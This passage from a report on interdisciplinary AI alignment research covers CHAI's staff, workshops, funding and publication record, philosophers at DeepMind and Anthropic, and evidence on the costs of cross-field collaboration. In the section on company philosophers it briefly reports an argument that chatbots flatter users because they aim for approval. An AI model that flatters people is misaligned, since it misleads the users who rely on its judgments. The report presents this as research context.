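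Dragan's profile at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, *Anca Dragan*, still listed her DeepMind title in July 2026. The following month, Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman and several senior researchers left, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Dragan's position may have changed in the reorganisation, so anyone planning around it would need to check. She continued to work with CHAI's students after her leave began, and the bibliography dblp lists a 2025 paper on recommender systems that she wrote with the CHAI doctoral student Micah Carroll and others.

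Griffiths directed Berkeley's Institute of Cognitive and Brain Sciences before he moved to Princeton. He builds mathematical models of thinking by comparing what people do with the best solution to the problem they face. Computer scientists could probably use his model of teaching and his research on gambles so easily because they can put an equation about human choice straight into a program. A founder who recruits this kind of psychologist will have much less to translate between the two fields, but may end up with only the parts of psychology that already resemble computer science.

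Joseph Halpern, who died on 13 February 2026 aged 72, was a computer scientist at Cornell who worked on game theory, decision theory, causality and reasoning about knowledge. By his own account, quoted in the Cornell Daily Sun's *A Renaissance Man* (2026), he introduced himself in a talk to Princeton's economics department as a mathematician by training who called himself a computer scientist and was speaking about a subject studied mainly by philosophers. Russell's *CHAI 2022 Progress Report* (2022) includes in CHAI's output for 2021 a paper on probability by Halpern and Oliver Richardson, also at Cornell. Richardson also began working with Adam Gleave, then a CHAI doctoral student.

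Someone like Halpern can connect three fields without having to coordinate with other specialists, but such people are rare, and a center can lose that connection suddenly. Of the current core faculty, Michael Wellman at Michigan studies markets and game theory, and Lombrozo uses methods from analytic philosophy in her experiments, but neither covers the range that Halpern did.

### Where the fields meet

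Doctoral supervision is the clearest evidence of collaboration across disciplines. Vael Gates did a doctorate in neuroscience under Griffiths, specialising in computational cognitive science. Jaime Fernández Fisac, an engineering student, worked under both Griffiths and Dragan. Their names come first on the 2017 paper on people as teachers. Gates also worked with Dragan, Griffiths and the Berkeley engineer Anant Sahai on a study in which participants had to settle conflicts between several agents' preferences. It aimed to find out what people consider fair, as a standard for judging future AI systems.

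The benefit can last well beyond the degree. Fernández Fisac now runs his own group at Princeton, and when he extended the teaching model in 2026, he no longer needed a cognitive scientist as co-author. Supervising a shared student takes some of two professors' time for about five years and can produce a researcher who knows both fields.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert went further and took a doctorate in "Machine Ethics and Epistemology", after training in philosophy, sociology and political theory. With Roel Dobbe and Yonatan Mintz he wrote *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which argues for developing advanced AI democratically. A degree like this lets a student choose a question before choosing methods, but it is unclear which department would hire the graduate. Of the 22 alumni CHAI lists, five are assistant professors, all of whom trained in computer science or engineering. Gilbert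 heads a company called Hortus AI, and Gates is head of community at FAR.AI. Two careers are weak evidence, and Gilbert and Gates may not have wanted professorships, but a student considering such a degree should ask about jobs before starting.

In spring 2020 Russell taught a graduate course with professors of economics and philosophy on how to make decisions on behalf of many people. Unlike a guest lecture, a joint course makes the teachers agree on a reading list and explain their terms to each other every week. Its effect on CHAI's research is harder to see, because Russell and Andrew Critch had written up the main result he gives for this topic, the extension of Harsanyi's theorem, three years earlier. In August, CHAI (2020) announced five new affiliates, including Kolodny, who had recently designed an undergraduate course called "Moral Questions of Data Science".

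CHAI's annual workshop brings together far more people. The fifth, in 2021, took place online and drew over 150 participants from more than 100 institutions. The seventh, in June 2023, drew over 200 to Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. According to Russell (2023) in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, each of its eight subjects, including human cognition, began with a tutorial for everyone, followed by more detailed sessions, with no more than two running at a time. This design suits a mixed audience because newcomers learn the vocabulary first and specialists can't all split off into separate sessions.

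The organisers invited about 250 people to the tenth workshop, in June 2026. Discussions followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) lists fifteen suggested poster topics, including AI ethics, societal effects and bounded rationality (how to decide well with limited time and computing power), but not cognitive science, economics or social choice. The organisers welcomed other topics too, though an economist would have had to work out where they fitted in.

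In October 2022 CHAI held its first government-funded workshop, with money from the US National Science Foundation. Over three days in Berkeley, 51 people worked on a research agenda for AI systems that developers can prove safe. Most came from technical fields such as control theory and programming languages, but researchers in philosophy, health care, defence, media and law also took part. A sister workshop online covered ethical principles, human-centred design and governance. Russell says the Berkeley group's task was to make it possible to build what the ethical design process called for.

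That division keeps both discussions manageable, but it depends on ethicists being able to finish a specification and hand it to engineers, and the work on incomplete contracts suggests that they can't. A meeting on one shared question may work better. The December 2023 workshop on social choice, for example, led to a position paper with twelve authors. A large annual meeting is good for finding collaborators, but a founder who wants a joint paper would probably do better to invite a dozen people and give them a single problem.

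### Size, output and money

CHAI has grown mainly by adding affiliates. In 2020 it had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty, five staff and around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, about 25 of them doctoral students. By September 2026 it listed one more core professor and 12 more affiliates, though the two lists may define affiliates slightly differently.

The figures for the years between may be out of date. In April 2022 Russell repeated the 2020 headcount word for word, although the same report lists eight new affiliates, eight new graduate students and a new postdoc.

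Output figures are also hard to compare. CHAI researchers published 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021, or 36 a year. The total for May 2022 to April 2023 was 32, but Russell attributes these papers to "student researchers", so the apparent fall may come from counting fewer people. Six students finished doctorates in the earlier period and four in the later one. The people page has newer figures for membership and the tenth workshop for attendance, but neither source covers papers or income.

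Most of CHAI's money comes from gifts. CHAI's *About* lists its sponsors as Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Trust and CITRIS, a University of California technology research centre. Gifts make interdisciplinary work easier to fund, because the director doesn't have to convince a panel of computer scientists that philosophy is worth paying for, or the reverse. They also leave a centre dependent on a few donors' continued interest. The 2022 and 2023 reports describe the gifts but not their amounts, so a funder can't work out from the reports what a paper or a doctorate cost.

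The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, one of CHAI's partners, pays for some of the center's support by employing Russell's assistant, who works at the center. A new group without its own administrators could look for a similar arrangement.

### What the publication lists show

Russell said in 2020 that CHAI sent most of its papers to the most selective conferences in AI, machine learning and robotics. He wanted its approach to become normal in those fields rather than stay within a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community".

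The publication lists match the policy. For 2020 and 2021, Russell lists 25 papers at three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), excluding workshops. Griffiths, Lombrozo, Pouzo, Hadfield, Buchak, Kolodny and Holliday did not co-author any of them. The two psychologists, Griffiths and Lombrozo, are also missing from the 2023 list.

Work from other fields appears in 2023, but mostly from affiliates working without the core faculty. Hadfield published *Legal Markets* in the *Journal of Economic Literature*. She also wrote a paper with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and the philosopher Shannon Vallor on auditing algorithms for bias. CHAI's report includes both papers, and the second is a collaboration across fields, but Hadfield might well have written them without CHAI. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* is a better example of the center's own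 contribution. It is an "interdisciplinary synthesis" whose authors include Hadfield-Menell and Jonathan Stray, a CHAI scientist with degrees in computer science and journalism.

The lists are incomplete, and the 2020 selection leaves out the groups at Michigan and Cornell, and therefore most of Halpern's work. A psychologist can also improve an experiment in conversation without becoming an author. But if the fields were working together routinely, more of the people from outside computer science would co-author the main papers. On this evidence, CHAI is a computer science center with good access to other fields, and its joint projects depend on particular people.

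### Hiring specialists inside an AI company

A company can have a philosopher work alongside the people who train its models, whereas a university philosopher would first have to persuade a company to listen. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher, joined DeepMind in 2017. He argued that chatbots flatter people because they aim for users' approval, and flattery is the most efficient way to get it. According to Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), a Chinese account of his career, this work influenced how Google trains Gemini. DeepMind staff also use his team's framework for assessing a model's behaviour, which considers the interests of the AI system, its user, its developer and society.

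Researchers who work for an AI company are subject to its business decisions. After ChatGPT's success, Google merged its language model team into DeepMind, and Huxiu reports that the room for pure research shrank sharply. Google also agreed to let the US military use its AI for any lawful government purpose, although DeepMind had made a ban on military use a condition of its sale to Google in 2014. A philosopher at such a company can evidently change how a model responds to people but can't control who buys it.

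Anthropic employs philosophers too. Amanda Askell, who co-wrote OpenAI's case for hiring social scientists, has since led Anthropic's work on the character of its Claude models. Another philosopher there, Joe Carlsmith, gave a public talk in December 2025 on how human-like an AI system's motivations need to be for it to be safe. In *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) says he wrote the essay behind the talk before joining Anthropic and is speaking "only for myself".

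That is an ordinary disclaimer, and the talk shows that an employee can discuss such questions in public. But outsiders can't easily tell which of these ideas the company has adopted, or which it considered and dropped. CHAI's researchers have less influence over any particular model, but they can criticise every company without criticising their employer. Dragan's leave is a compromise between the two positions. She gains access to Gemini but gives up most of her time at Berkeley.

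### Commissioning work field by field

A funder can also leave specialists where they are and pay them to work on alignment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with an initial £15 million. The project's research agenda has separate sections of open problems for specialists in fields such as cognitive science, economic theory and computational complexity (the study of how much computation a problem requires).

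Giving grants to researchers at other institutions makes recruitment much easier. An economist can take a grant, stay in an economics department and publish in economics journals, without moving to Berkeley or learning to train a neural network. The funder can also try ten fields at once and drop the ones that produce little, which a center with permanent professors cannot do.

The drawback of a call for proposals is that someone has to state the problem before the specialist arrives. The question of how a machine should serve owners with different beliefs would have suited a call, because it fits in a paragraph and an economist could answer it without meeting a programmer. A call would probably have missed the problem of the robot and the vase, because a computer scientist listing questions for economists would have had no reason to include a problem from contract law.

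The funder also has to combine the results, which takes staff who can follow both a proof in economics and an experiment in psychology. If it can't hire them, it would do better to fund a center where such people already work.

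## What working across fields costs, and how to limit it

Nobody has measured what an alignment group loses by working across fields. The available numbers come from physics journals, biomedical careers, US research centers, and government grants in Australia and Britain. The US National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) reports that there are few studies of science teams in particular, so much of the advice on running them comes from research on other kinds of team. A founder can use the available numbers to see which losses tend to be large, but not to predict how many papers a particular group will lose.

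### How divided is the field?

The study closest to alignment is Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 into AI safety (problems such as loss of control) and AI ethics (problems such as bias and accountability). Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community.

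Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few well-connected people hold the safety and ethics communities together, but their evidence for this is weaker. The top 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-authorship paths between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration appears however the authors are labeled. Better evidence of a divide is that chains of up to five co-authorships connect only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% with shuffled labels. Even so, 51% of the authors with two or more papers had published work that matched keywords from both sides.

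This divide differs somewhat from the one that matters to a center like CHAI, which is between disciplines. The study counts two computer scientists as a bridge if one works on safety and the other on ethics, but not a psychologist and a computer scientist who both write about safety. It also doesn't measure how much extra effort joint papers took or whether they were any better.

### Peer review

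Many researchers think reviewers treat interdisciplinary papers badly. In *Not real or too soft?* (2025), a survey about publishing interdisciplinary software engineering research, 14 participants described reviewers who lacked the expertise to judge their work.

Journals' actual decisions suggest a smaller problem. In *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025) studied 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 journals from one physics publisher, including rejected ones. They measured the breadth of each manuscript's topic and references separately. Journals were 1.2 percentage points less likely to accept a manuscript whose topic was one standard deviation broader, and 0.9 points more likely to accept one whose references were one standard deviation broader. Both effects are small, since the journals accepted a little over half of manuscripts. Manuscripts on broad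 topics did no worse if they also cited broadly, or if they went to a journal that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary.

The sample contains few papers that join fields as distant as philosophy and computer science, and the penalty could be larger for such papers. It also leaves out manuscripts that never appeared in a public database, and these probably include many of the weakest.

At the selective AI conferences that CHAI prefers, a paper's topic can make more difference to whether it is accepted. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) compared topics at one of these conferences, ICLR, from 2021 to 2026. Among papers with reviewer scores of about 5.5, the acceptance rate was 21 percentage points higher in the favoured topics than in the unfavoured ones. The paper did not compare narrow with interdisciplinary work, but a group planning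 to publish at these conferences should find out how its topic fares.

### Fewer papers, better cited

Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015) made the best-known estimate of lost output in *Prominent but Less Productive*, a draft of an article published in 2017. They studied almost 900 scientists at US research centers and their 32,000 articles, and scored each article by how many fields its references covered, how evenly, and how far apart those fields were. A scientist at the 80th percentile of this score published 24 papers and had 297 citations, compared with 26 papers and 253 citations for one at the 20th percentile.

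That is about 8% fewer papers and 17% more citations. The citation figure leaves out the effect of publishing less, and once Leahey and colleagues included it, the overall effect on citations was slightly negative. Results were also less predictable, with more papers that were heavily cited and more that few people cited.

Most of the delay seems to come before a paper reaches a journal. Leahey (2017) explains in *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* that researchers have to learn new concepts and methods and then make themselves understood to colleagues. The direct evidence for poor communication is weak, because it comes from a survey covering 68 papers and the differences were only marginally significant. Two other results are more useful to a founder. People who kept working with the same collaborators lost less output,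 and drawing on many closely related fields did not reduce output.

People usually justify these drawbacks by arguing that unusual combinations of ideas produce important work. In 2013 Brian Uzzi and colleagues found that papers were most likely to become highly cited when they drew mainly on familiar combinations of sources but added a few unusual ones. Leahey and colleagues reproduced this pattern in their own sample. However, Xiang and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.887 between Uzzi's measure of novelty and a standard measure of interdisciplinarity, so research on novelty and research on interdisciplinarity are largely measuring the same thing. For an alignment group, the pattern favours a paper that is mostly conventional computer science with one well-chosen idea from elsewhere, like CHAI's work on people as teachers. It can't show that such a paper makes AI safer, because citations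 measure only other researchers' attention.

### Distance between campuses

Working across universities may hinder a project more than working across fields. A 2005 study by Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler, listed in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, examined 62 collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects whose lead researchers came from more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as the others, but projects spread over more universities reported fewer and were less well coordinated.

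Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, found the same problem with distance in 491 projects. Teams did better when they divided responsibility for tasks and took steps to pass knowledge between investigators, but teams spread across several universities did less of both. In a 2008 analysis of 3,911 pairs of collaborators, Cummings and Kiesler found that having worked together before reduced the harm from both distance and disciplinary differences.

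*Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams* (Cummings, 2010) offers explanations that include less informal conversation, more delays and more misunderstandings. Universities may also differ in which journals they value, how they order authors' names and when they teach.

These projects took place before video calls were routine, and the teams may have rated their own success too highly. The pattern is still a warning for CHAI, whose core faculty work on several campuses and whose philosophers and economists are affiliates. A founder who needs to work with a psychologist every week should probably choose a good one nearby, even if a more famous one is available in another state.

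### Grants and careers

Interdisciplinary proposals are less likely to win funding. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals to an Australian government scheme over five years. They scored each from 0, for a single field, to 1, for an even mix of very different fields. Their fitted curve is

chance of funding = 1 / (1 + exp(1.355 + 0.403 × score))

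which gives 20.5% at a score of 0 and 14.7% at a score of 1. A researcher would need to write about five proposals per grant in the first case and seven in the second. Bromham and colleagues could not measure the quality of the proposals, so they don't know whether the panels were biased or the broader proposals were worse. Xiang and colleagues cite later research in which the penalty was smaller when the panels were not organised by discipline, which suggests that at least part of it comes from the panels.

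Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021) report a more hopeful result in *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding*. Using data on 44,419 British grants, they compared researchers funded by at least two of the seven national research councils with those funded by only one. They matched 709 pairs with similar records from 2006 to 2010. Over the next eight years, the researchers with more than one funder won more grants and larger ones.

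Both findings can be true, because someone who applies often enough can win more grants despite a lower success rate. Sun and colleagues had no data on rejected proposals, and everyone they matched had already won a grant. Their result is encouraging for an established professor but is weak evidence about a new graduate's chances. They also found that interdisciplinary researchers' papers received fewer citations in the first five years, which is another reason for a young researcher to be careful.

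The career risk looks highest in the early years. In *Slow convergence*, Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024) followed 154,021 people with biomedical doctorates. Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% stopped publishing within about eight years, while half of the moderately interdisciplinary group took more than 20 years to stop. The least interdisciplinary quarter also stopped sooner than the moderate group, so some breadth seems better than either extreme. People who stop publishing may have moved to good jobs in industry, which is especially likely in AI.

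Pay may depend on which field a student starts from. Kniffin, Hanks and colleagues (2020) found in *Dissertators with Distantly Related Foci Face Divergent Near-Term Outcomes* that interdisciplinary graduates earned less in their first year after the doctorate. Among them, those in lower-paying fields tended to earn more if they combined distant topics, while those in higher-paying fields did better by staying narrow. By that pattern, a philosopher might earn more by learning machine learning, while a computer scientist might earn less by learning philosophy. Strong research may not protect interdisciplinary scientists later in their careers. According to Fini's *Our study shows multidisciplinarity is a risky career move*, colleagues penalise them more when they perform better.

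### The Future of Humanity Institute

A group can also clash with the department that houses it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including the risks from AI. Its staff included philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists, but it belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy.

According to the institute, the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed in April 2024. Anders Sandberg, who had worked there for many years, described a clash between a group that liked to move quickly and a faculty with rigid rules and slow decisions. He also accepted that the institute had put too little effort into its relationship with the faculty. Oxford praised the institute's contribution but explained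 the closure only as the result of one of its regular reviews of how to organise its research.

These accounts are compatible, but Oxford's gives no specific reasons, so an outsider can't tell how much of the trouble came from mixing fields and how much was an ordinary administrative dispute. Either way, a freeze on fundraising meant that willing donors could not solve the problem. Before placing a group in a department, a founder should get written answers about who approves appointments, who can refuse outside money, and whether the group may move to another department if relations break down.

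### What a weekly meeting costs

A one-hour meeting of eight people takes eight hours of working time. Held weekly for 40 weeks, it takes 320 hours, or eight 40-hour weeks. If everyone also spends an hour preparing for each meeting, the total doubles. The meeting length, group size, number of weeks and preparation time are rough assumptions that a group should replace with its own figures.

| Option | Time assumed | Hours |
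|---|---|---|
| Consulting one specialist | Six one-hour calls between two people, and eight hours for the specialist to read drafts | 20 |
| Reading the literature | One researcher for two full weeks | 80 |
| Weekly meeting | Eight people for 40 weeks | 320 |
| Sharing a doctoral student | Over five years, 200 hours from a second supervisor and 800 hours for the student to learn the second field | 1,000 |

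Reading is enough when the other field has stated its result precisely and the group only needs to apply it, as with the Borda theorem. Consulting a specialist makes sense when the group can state its question but doesn't know whether someone has answered it, or whether a borrowed result still holds in the new setting. A new theorem about combining preferences is an example.

A shared student is worthwhile when a line of research will need both sets of skills for years, as with experiments on how people teach machines. This arrangement takes about 200 hours a year, less than the weekly meeting, but hiring a student won't help with a question that needs an answer by the summer.

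The weekly meeting is justified when people from different fields disagree about what the problem is, or when engineering decisions keep reopening that question, as with whose ratings should count in training a chatbot. Suppose that without the meeting, a doctoral student might spend a year, or 1,600 hours, on a badly chosen problem. The meeting takes 320 hours, so even with no other benefit, it saves as much time as it takes if it lowers the chance of this mistake by 20 percentage points. Consulting a specialist takes 20 hours, so it needs to lower the chance by only 1.25 points. A group should therefore usually consult a specialist first and start a regular meeting only if the specialist's answers keep changing the question.

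Fewer people would also help. COSSA's *NRC Report Offers Guidance on Team Science* lists large size, diverse membership and geographic dispersion among seven features that make teams harder to coordinate. With three people, the same meeting takes 120 hours, and the other five can join when the discussion concerns them.

### Signs of failure and what to do about them

One way collaboration fails is that the specialist joins after the problem has been formalised. This has happened when the specialist first receives a draft full of equations, and their comments end up in the related work section. The group can avoid this by holding the first conversation before anyone writes down an objective function, and by letting the specialist rewrite the question. The National Academies committee recommends that teams develop a shared language and agree a charter, a short document setting out how they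 will work. An alignment group's charter could also name the person who can say that the formal problem has left out something important. If the question hasn't changed at all after a few months, the group should go back to occasional consultation to save time.

Researchers who borrow a concept from another field can overlook the conditions it depends on. This happens when someone applies Harsanyi's theorem to people with different beliefs, or assumes that every reward model is a Borda count. A group can prevent this by listing every condition of a borrowed result and noting whether each one holds in the new setting. Someone from the original field should then check the list, which may take only an hour or two.

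Researchers from different fields sometimes stop working together and publish separately. They have an incentive to do so, since Leahey and colleagues found that scientists who wrote separate papers in different fields published more, while those who combined distant fields within a paper published less. A funder who counts papers will therefore see a group's count rise as its members stop collaborating. Funders should ask how many papers have authors from two fields and what each author contributed. The group can help by giving two or three people a shared dataset or question and keeping them together for a second project, when collaborating should be easier. If they still publish separately after that, separate grants would cost less.

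Junior members may not fit any department's hiring criteria. A supervisor can check early by asking which departments would interview the student and what each would expect to see on a CV. If nobody can name one, the student needs several papers that a single field will recognise, and can build the interdisciplinary work around them. The National Academies committee wants tenure committees to give credit for publishing in interdisciplinary journals and for different kinds of authorship, but a student can't wait for universities to change their rules. A center should get a department's criteria in writing before it appoints a junior researcher, and a funder could pay for posts that last beyond the first few years after the doctorate, when most people who leave research do so.
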